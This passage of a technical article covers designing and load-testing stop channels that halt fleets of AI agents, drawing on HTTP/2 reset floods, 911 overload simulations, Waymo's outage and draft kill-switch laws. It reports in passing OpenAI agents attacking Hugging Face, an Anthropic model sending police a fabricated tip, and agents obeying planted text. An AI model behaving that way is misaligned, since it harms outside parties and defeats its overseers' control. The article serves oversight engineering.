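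This happens with little warning. At 90 stop signals a second, arriving at random times, a new one still waits only about 50 milliseconds on average. Above 100 a second, the wait keeps growing for as long as signals arrive at that rate.

### Cancelled work that still uses capacity

Cancelling a request is a kind of stop signal, and in August 2023 attackers used it to flood some of the internet's largest networks. HTTP/2, a protocol browsers and websites use to communicate, lets a browser keep many requests open on one connection, and servers typically cap the number at 100. A browser can cancel a request it no longer needs, such as one for an image the reader has scrolled past. The cancelled request immediately stops counting towards the cap, so the browser can send another.

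Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) describes an attack in which machines sent a request, cancelled it and sent the next one without waiting for a reply. The server at the front of a website passed each request to other servers behind it, which could not clear the cancelled work as fast as new work arrived. In a demonstration, a client sent 1,000 requests to a server with a cap of 100, and the server detected no violation.

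Cloudflare, which shields websites from DDoS attacks, received up to 201 million requests a second from about 20,000 machines, or roughly 10,000 from each. *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date* (Kiner and April, 2023) reports a peak of more than 398 million requests a second at Google. At Cloudflare, the first wave disrupted about 1% of all requests, and a later attack disrupted about 12% for a few seconds. Some of these errors did not appear on customers' dashboards because the requests failed before reaching the part of the system that wrote the logs. A gateway should therefore log each stop order when it arrives, before the order joins any queue.

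An agent could produce the same overload by accident. Khan's tests showed that many tools keep running after a framework has cancelled them. Suppose an agent is allowed five open jobs at a time with outside services, each job takes ten minutes, and cancelling a job frees its slot at once. If cancellations are exempt from the rate limit, an agent that starts and cancels 2 jobs a second could have about 1,200 still running after ten minutes. The gateway should free a slot only when the service confirms that the job has ended.

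Cloudflare responded by counting each client's cancellations and closing the connection of any client that abused them. In 2025 three researchers at Tel Aviv University published a variant called MadeYouReset, in which the attacker sends deliberately faulty messages that the protocol requires the server to answer by cancelling the request itself. A server that counts only the client's cancellations misses these. According to the researchers, quoted in The Hacker News' *New HTTP/2 'MadeYouReset' Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could get around the cap of 100 and send many thousands of requests, enough to crash some products by exhausting their memory.

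*MadeYouReset* (Forster, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flaw affected relatively few types of server software, because most of the widely used ones had added suitable defences by then. The HTTP/2 standard advises servers to track and limit the use of features that attackers could abuse. For an agent gateway, that means counting every cancelled job against the agent that started it, including jobs that the gateway cancelled because of a time limit or a faulty request.

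### Emergency calls and redialling

The American emergency number, 911, is an exempt channel by law. Mobile networks must pass on every emergency call without checking whether the caller is a subscriber. In *9-1-1 DDoS*, Guri, Mirsky and Elovici (2016) estimated how many infected phones it would take to overload the system. They wrote software that changes a phone's identity before each call, so that nobody can block it, and tested it on a small laboratory network. They then simulated an attack on a model of North Carolina's emergency network, with 188 call centres and 775 call-taker positions.

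The team assumed that a call taker needs only about six seconds to recognise a false call. Even so, 6,000 phones, or about eight per call-taker position, kept 20% of landline callers and 50% of mobile callers from getting through. With 50,000 phones, nearly 90% of mobile callers gave up. The team also simulated attacks on the whole country.

| Infected phones | Landline callers who give up | Mobile callers who give up |
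|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 15% |
| 200,000 | 23% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 40% | 64% |
| 800,000 | 49% | 74% |

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the state model relies on a 2008 survey and the team had to fill gaps in the national data with estimates. The more useful finding for agents is that much of the load came from honest callers redialling. In the simulation, a blocked caller had an 85% chance of redialling, after 20 seconds on average, and the attack with 6,000 phones increased the number of genuine calls by 160%.

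Monitors that repeat unanswered stop orders add to a flood in the same way. The gateway should acknowledge each order as soon as it arrives, and send a second message once the agent has stopped. A monitor that has received the acknowledgement can safely wait ten seconds before repeating the order. With that change, the three monitors in the example would send 3 orders a second instead of 150.

### Merging repeated stops

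The gateway can also merge repeated stop orders. When an order arrives for a run that already has a stop waiting or in force, the gateway records the sender and discards the order. The 150 orders a second in the example concern only ten agents, so the gateway needs to carry out only ten. However many orders the monitors send, 50 agents need at most 50 stops, which take half a second.

This works only if the gateway can discard duplicates quickly. If each takes 0.1 milliseconds, 150 duplicates a second use 1.5% of the gateway's time. If the gateway first looks up every sender in a remote database and needs 6.7 milliseconds for each duplicate, they use all of its time. Emergency call centres have this problem because a person has to answer each call to learn that it is a repeat. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts several calls about one stalled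 car as a single incident, but notes that every call still added to the dispatchers' work.

Merging can also lose a genuine order. If the gateway merges a genuine stop order into a forged one that is still waiting for verification, it loses both when it rejects the forgery. It should merge an order only into one it has already verified. An order to terminate an agent should replace an earlier order to pause it, since discarding the second order as a duplicate would leave the agent paused. The gateway must also retry any stop that fails, because it has discarded the repeats that would have prompted another attempt.

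### One message for a whole group

Merging doesn't help when the orders are distinct. If each of the 50 agents has started nine sub-agents, there are 500 programs to stop, and stopping them one by one takes five seconds. A single order to stop everything that belongs to a task, or everything that uses a particular tool, takes 10 milliseconds. The gateway has to keep that order in force for programs that join the group later, or a sub-agent that starts a second after the order will keep running.

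A power cut in San Francisco showed what can happen when a fleet has no such message. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. A backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

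Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, according to company figures in SFMTA's filing. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the cars in the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If all 829 cars had sent a request at once, and all 70 operators had been free and needed 30 seconds per request, the last car would have waited about six minutes for an answer.

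None of these requests was false or malicious. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time Waymo had more cars and the outage was larger, so many cars requested the same confirmation at once. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

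A Waymo product director said that in a regional outage the company can now send the answer to the whole fleet, so individual cars don't need to request it (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One message could replace hundreds of requests. But the message gives permission to proceed, so a mistaken one could send every car through junctions where it should wait. A group order that lets agents act therefore needs the same strict checks as an order to resume.

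### Caps for each sender and capacity for each side

A cap on each sender limits the damage that one faulty monitor can do, but it has to leave room for the largest burst that a working monitor might send. A monitor that watches 50 agents needs a bucket of at least 50 permits, or it can't stop them all at once. Cloudflare set its cap too low when it responded to the Rapid Reset attacks by lowering its cap on open requests to 64. Many browsers treat 100 as the limit, and some pages, such as image galleries, cause them to send that many at once. The server rejected the 36 requests above the cap, and a separate defence counted the rejections as misbehaviour and closed the connection. Legitimate visitors could not load the page until Cloudflare raised the cap to 100.

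An agent gateway should never disconnect a monitor for sending too many stop orders, since the next order may be the important one. It should merge repeated orders before it applies the cap, so that repeats don't use up the permits the monitor needs for new orders. Suppose each monitor's bucket holds 50 permits and refills at one a second, and a monitor keeps sending stop orders for ten agents, five times a second each. Without merging, these 50 orders a second soon empty the bucket. If the monitor then starts sending an order to stop an eleventh agent at the same rate, that order takes 11 seconds on average to get through.

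Reserving some capacity for ordinary traffic keeps a flood of stop signals from halting everything. Some of that traffic matters even in an emergency, such as lease renewals, audit records and requests to release money that a stopped agent had set aside. If stop signals may use at most 80 of the gateway's 100 slots a second, the other 20 remain available. But without merging, the reservation makes stop signals wait longer. Their backlog reaches 4,200 after a minute, and the order to stop the eleventh agent waits almost 53 seconds. During that wait, the agent can use the ordinary slots to take up to 125 more actions.

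The table compares these remedies one minute into the flood. It assumes that refusing or discarding an order takes 0.1 milliseconds.

| Remedy | Wait for the order to stop the eleventh agent | Ordinary actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds | 0 |
| 20 slots a second for ordinary work | 53 seconds | 20 |
| Cap on each monitor, counting repeats | 11 seconds on average | About 95 |
| Merging | At most about 10 milliseconds | About 98 |

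Merging works best here because the flood consists of repeats. The cap is still necessary because a faulty monitor could send 10,000 duplicates a second, which would use all the gateway's capacity even at 0.1 milliseconds each. The reservation matters when a flood of distinct orders gets past both merging and the cap. With merging in place, it adds little delay, since 50 distinct stops at 80 a second take about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.5.

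The emergency-call simulation supports reserving capacity. Some call centres in North Carolina had lines that only landline callers could use, and Guri and colleagues found that adding more phones to the attack beyond 25,000 did not make service worse for landline callers. Charlotte had no such lines, and an attack by 6,000 phones across the state was enough to shut out about 80% of its callers.

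A reserved line helps little if nobody is free to answer it. Waymo has a hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. During the power cut, emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, according to SFMTA. One call lasted 53 minutes. In another case, a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo blamed the hotline's slow answers, too, on the surge in requests from its cars. The hotline therefore probably shared staff or systems with the overloaded service.

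Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for large failures. Waymo has promised more staff for major incidents and a triage system that ranks operational problems by priority. A California law with a July 2026 deadline also requires operators of driverless cars to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds. Builders of AI agents should check that the stop channel has its own processor time, memory and database connections, and its own staff if stops need human approval.

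### Alerts that a person has to read

A monitor that doesn't stop agents by itself sends alerts to a person, who can handle far fewer than a gateway can. Industrial plants have standards for alarm rates because their control systems can set off alarms faster than anyone can respond, and some plants have averaged more than 1,000 an hour. The International Society of Automation (ISA) considers fewer than six alarms an hour very likely acceptable for one operator, about 12 the most that is manageable, and more than 30 very likely too many.

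The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, even ten in ten minutes is manageable only briefly, and only if the alarms are simple. ISA acknowledges that some people disagree with its numbers, which depend on how complicated the response is. Working out what an agent was trying to do may well take longer than responding to a simple plant alarm, so the limits for agents should probably be lower.

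Fifty agents can easily exceed these limits. If each raises one alert every two hours, the person on duty gets 25 an hour, about twice the manageable rate. Keeping the total below six an hour would limit each agent to about one alert every eight hours. If all 50 fail together, they produce 50 alerts at once, five times the threshold for a flood.

The monitor can merge alerts the way the gateway merges stop orders. For example, it could send one alert that 50 agents have lost contact with the payment service, with the full list attached. It should group alerts by cause rather than by time, because an unrelated alert that arrives during the flood may be the most serious. It can also use the two thresholds in the definition of a flood. If it starts grouping alerts above ten in ten minutes and stops below five, it won't keep switching back and forth when the rate hovers around ten.

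Faulty alarms that go off repeatedly need separate treatment. In a university thesis comparing two companies' alarms with industry standards, Hills found that very frequent alarms distort the measurements used to judge a system. If one broken sensor produces 900 of a day's 1,000 alerts, the daily average mostly reflects that sensor. The builder should fix or silence it before checking whether the other 100 are too many.

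### Priority inflation

Priority also stops working when people mark too much as urgent, a problem known as priority inflation. In Virtamo's formulas for two classes, dividing the ordinary wait by the urgent wait gives

W2 / W1 = 1 / (1 − ρ1 − ρ2)

If the gateway is 95% busy, an ordinary request waits 20 times as long as an urgent one, no matter how many requests are already in the urgent class. Every team therefore has a good reason to mark its own requests as urgent, whatever the other teams do. In the earlier two-class example, if every team does this, their requests get through only about one millisecond sooner, but stop signals wait 20 times as long as before.

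People who read alerts lose even more, because they come to ignore the label. If only 5 alerts in 100 need an immediate response but 50 are labeled urgent, nine out of ten urgent alerts could have waited, and the person on duty will soon treat them all that way. Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, lists a target mix of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority, and recommends action when more than 15% of alarms are high priority.

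A builder can track the same shares for a gateway's traffic. When the top class grows past its threshold, somebody should review the latest additions and move most of them to a lower class. Stop signals should have a class closed to all other traffic, so that a slow review cannot delay them. The daily allowance of urgent marks described earlier also helps.

### Restarting agents gradually

After someone fixes the cause of a stop, the returning agents can create a new burst. If all 50 resume together with full buckets, they can send 1,000 actions at once and recreate the ten-second backlog. Bringing them back in groups of five can still leave a backlog. When the last group returns, the other 45 agents may already be using 90 of the gateway's 100 actions a second, and the last group's regular traffic takes the remaining ten. If the last group's buckets are full, they can add a burst of 100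 actions that the gateway has no spare capacity to clear. Each agent should therefore return with an empty bucket, which limits it to 2 actions a second from the start.

Returning the agents in groups is still worthwhile because the repair may have failed. If it has, five agents misbehave instead of 50, and the gateway can hold back the rest. The gap between groups has to be longer than the time needed to detect a problem. With one group a minute, the last agents return after nine minutes, which is too soon if the monitors take half an hour to raise an alert. A random delay for each agent within a group also keeps five copies of the same agent from making the same calls at once.

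Work piles up while agents are stopped. If the fleet normally takes 60 actions a second and stops for an hour, 216,000 actions are waiting when it returns. Under the fleet-wide limit of 90 a second suggested earlier, the agents can work through the backlog at 30 a second, so clearing it takes two hours. The gateway has little spare capacity during that time, so the operator should first delete work that no longer needs doing, such as reminders about invoices that customers have since paid.

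## Testing the stop path under load

A stop test on a quiet system can be misleading. In the 50-agent example, a signal that joins the ordinary queue waits at most 10 milliseconds when the gateway has little to do, but 10 seconds when every agent has just emptied its bucket. The tests should therefore start with a full backlog. The builder should introduce outages, old signals and floods later, one at a time, to be able to tell which caused a failure.

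### What to measure

Stop latency ends when the last action takes effect, so the builder has to measure it where actions take effect. In a test, a stand-in can replace each outside service, record when every action arrives and do nothing else. The gateway's log would miss actions that bypass the gateway and jobs that a service had already accepted. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga similarly argues that in real incidents the receiving system's log is independent evidence, while the agent's account of itself is only a claim.

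| Result | What to record |
|---|---|
| Stop latency | The median and the 99th percentile, from sending the order to the last action |
| Later actions | How many took effect after the order arrived |
| False stops | Agents that stopped without a genuine order |
| Harm to unrelated work | Delays and losses among the other agents, compared with a run without a stop |

The 99th percentile is the latency that only one stop in 100 exceeds. An average can look tolerable even when some stops are very slow. If 98 stops take 20 milliseconds and two take ten seconds, the average is 0.22 seconds, but the 99th percentile is ten seconds. A stop that never works has to count as a failure, because it has no latency and test software may otherwise leave it out of the figures.

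The tester also has to keep watching long enough. If an outside job can run for ten minutes, a trial that ends after one minute will miss anything the job does later.

### Six tests in order

The first test fills the backlog to the worst level that the limits permit and sends no stop signal. Fifty scripts with full buckets put 1,000 actions in the queue and keep it there by using their 2 new permits a second. Scripts work better than live models here because they produce the same load every time. The load should include the longest action the gateway allows, since a stop signal may have to wait for it to finish. It should also include requests that the gateway will refuse, because refusing them takes time. If each refusal takes 0.1 milliseconds, twenty runaway agents sending 500 requests a second each would take up all of the gateway's time.

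Once the backlog is in place and some retries, sub-agents and scheduled jobs are under way, the tester stops one agent, then all 50 with a single order, then all 50 with separate orders. After each stop, a script tries the stopped agent's credentials on every service the agent could reach. Khan's four guarantees for approvals, rejections, resumed runs and cancellations are a useful checklist for this test.

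Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this kind of test a stand-down drill and argues that agents should have no access to systems until they pass it. The article also recommends running the drill while agents work as a team, as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal whether another agent finishes the stopped agent's task.

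Next, the tester disables the part of the gateway that receives orders, leaves the part that carries out actions running, and stops the fleet by the out-of-band route. The tester then restores the gateway and disables the identity service. Stop orders should still work, but orders to resume should fail. The tester should run each outage twice, once with the service off and once with it taking a minute to answer, because software often detects a dead service at once but waits for a slow one. If the agents have leases, the tester should also block renewals and check that every agent stops on time.

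For the replay test, the tester records a genuine stop order, restarts the agent and sends the recording. The agent should keep working. Replayed resume orders and lease renewals should not restart a stopped agent. The tester should send a new, genuine stop order after each replay, because a gateway that had started rejecting everything would otherwise pass.

The tester floods the stop path first with the 150 repeated orders a second from the earlier example, then with distinct orders, then with orders that have invalid signatures. During each flood, the tester also sends a genuine order to stop one more agent, and keeps doubling the flood rate until that order misses its target. The builder can then compare that rate with the highest rate at which the monitors could send orders.

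The last test restarts the gateway and then the agents. Stopped agents should stay stopped, but they won't if the gateway kept its list of them only in memory. Discarded actions should not reappear. Sending another stop order halfway through the restart checks whether the channel still works while the agents are returning.

All six tests leave out the people who have to detect a fault and decide to stop the agent. A separate drill should include them, beginning with a harmless fault that the monitors ought to catch and ending when the agent stops. Detection can take far longer than the other steps. According to TechRadar, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. The first drills can run during office hours, but later ones should include a night or a weekend.

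Before starting, the tester should confirm that the agents can reach only the stand-ins. TechRadar also reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

### How many trials to run

Suppose that 1% of stops miss the target. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is then 0.99^n. To claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops meet the target, the builder needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

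0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The builder therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. Twenty clean trials, which may feel like plenty, support a claim of only about 86%.

| Share of stops that meet the target | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A good system can fail this test by bad luck. If one stop in 1,000 misses the target, the chance of at least one miss in 299 trials is 26%. The builder can instead plan 473 trials and allow one failure. That test supports the same claim, and this system would pass it 92% of the time. The builder has to choose between the two plans before testing starts. Someone who repeats a failed test until it passes could approve a bad system. A system that misses 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a single run of 299 trials, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of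 ten runs.

The trials also have to be independent. An order that stops 50 agents at once counts as one trial, since a single fault could delay all 50. If filling the backlog, stopping an agent and resetting the system takes a minute, 299 trials take about five hours and can run overnight. The result applies only to the load and software version tested. For example, a builder who copies the design of OpenAI's Control Room can't assume their system will meet its stated 35-second target until they have tested it at their own worst load.

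### An acceptance table for the 50 agents

The figures in this table are illustrative. They are for a setup in which the gateway checks a list of stopped agents before each action, gives stop orders priority, merges repeated ones and stores the keys for checking signatures. The out-of-band route is a cloud account that can shut down the agents' machines, and the agents have no leases.

| Test | Clean trials | Stop latency, median / longest | Later actions, at most | False stops, at most | Other agents' work |
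|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, full backlog | 299 | 0.05 s / 0.2 s | 1 | 0 | At most 0.05 s extra delay |
| All 50 with one order, full backlog | 299 | 0.05 s / 0.2 s | 1 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| All 50 through the cloud account, gateway not receiving orders | 59 | 25 s / 40 s | 4,000 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| One agent, identity service down | 59 | 0.05 s / 0.2 s | 1 | 0 | At most 0.05 s extra delay |
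| Old order, then a genuine one | 20 | 0.05 s / 0.2 s | 1 | 0 | At most 0.05 s extra delay |
| One more agent during 150 repeated orders a second | 299 | 0.05 s / 0.2 s | 1 | 0 | At least 95 actions a second |
| One agent during a restart | 20 | 0.05 s / 0.2 s | 1 | 0 | No action waits more than 1 s |

All 299 trials have to stay within the limits. If they do, the builder can claim with 95% confidence that the 99th-percentile latency is within the allowed maximum. The gateway carries out one action at a time, so only the action in progress when the order arrives should still take effect. The replay test needs fewer trials because its result depends little on chance, and replaying 20 different old orders would be more informative than replaying one order 299 times.

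Stopping the agents through the cloud account allows 4,000 later actions because shutting down their machines doesn't empty the gateway's queue. If the shutdown takes 30 seconds, the agents add 3,000 actions to the 1,000 already waiting, and the gateway needs 40 seconds to carry out all 4,000. An operator who could also cut the gateway's outgoing connections within five seconds would reduce the total to about 500. If 4,000 is too many, the builder should add that second control before launch, because testing won't reduce the number.

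### What laws and official guidance require

None of the main laws, bills and official guides seems to set a time limit in seconds for stopping an agent, require a test under load, or specify how stop signals should rank against other traffic.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Speed of a stop | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with its start postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No limit | General tests under Article 9 |
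| UK NCSC advice, August 2026 | Interim advice | "Immediately" | Regular checks of the agents' isolation |
| NIST–NSA–CISA guide, October 2026 | Voluntary | Rapid, with no figure | Drills, attacks on the controls, and checks before a restart |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee in late November 2026 | No figure reported | None reported |

Article 14 covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, which many agents are not. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The safe-state requirement supports letting a batch of database changes finish before the agent stops. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has set in advance, and the 299-trial rule is one such threshold. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed these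 duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covers a wider range of agents. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its recommendation that operators should always be able to "pull the plug". The agency warns that this may take more than ending the agent's process, and suggests controls that restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency also recommends separating the agents, their supporting systems and the servers that run the models where possible. That separation would help the outage tests, because an overloaded agent would be less likely to disable the stop path. The NCSC is working on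 formal guidance to replace this advice.

The American guide comes closest to a test programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published it on 16 October 2026. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the term to an executive order that tells agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

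The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Before a restart, operators should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these steps and predicts that courts and insurers will come to treat the voluntary practices as a benchmark. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment and have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails. Builders can include monitor failure in the outage tests by switching off a monitor and checking what the agents do.

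The guide's definition of a control incident excludes an agent that follows planted text, because the guide treats that agent as instructed. This gap matters for agents in ordinary use. TechRadar criticises it, along with the guide's focus on AI developers, since about half of the recent incidents affected outside parties. A stop test should include an agent following planted instructions, because its operator will want to stop it just as quickly.

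NIST also plans to update its general guidance on incident response. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If so, the update would be a good place for a time limit on automatic stops.

### Bills in the US Congress

According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Throttling is a rate cut, so the bill covers milder responses than its name suggests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if an operator offering the system to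 others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The 15 days are for reporting an incident. The department would have to issue rules within 90 days after the bill became law, and those rules could set a time limit for stopping or require tests. On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

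Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill may not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast notes that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. A law about stopping agents can therefore exclude a developer's tests, even when those tests are the riskiest time to run agents.

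ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that two other proposals had made little progress by late September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for controlling agents. An AI Emergency Button Act reached the House on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. California Governor Gavin Newsom has asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. Gulf News reports that these recommendations will include independent checks of whether the shutoffs work. The accounts of the federal bills do not mention such checks.

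If a government ordered a developer to shut down a model, the developer's customers would lose it without warning. Their agents might stop halfway through a task despite working correctly. Builders can prepare by cutting off the model in the middle of a test run and checking that the gateway still discards the backlog and releases any money the agent had reserved.

### How many organisations can stop their agents

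The available figures suggest that few organisations have tested a stop at all. Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, asked 459 security and compliance professionals whether their organisations had a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. ITPro reports that 79% did not, more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

Kiteworks has a commercial interest in finding a large gap, and people who answer a security vendor's survey may not be typical. The 79% also seems to combine organisations that have no way to stop an agent with those that have one but haven't tested it. The first group has to build a stop path, while the second might need only a few nights of testing. The question doesn't mention load, so some of the 96 may have tested only on a lightly loaded system.

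Even a thorough test covers only the agents the tester knows about. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that an operator would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Practitioners cited in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend listing every agent, giving each its own identity and issuing credentials that expire. The builder can compare that list with the gateway's log and the model provider's bill. An agent that appears on the bill but not in the log is probably bypassing the gateway, so a stop order issued there would not reach it.
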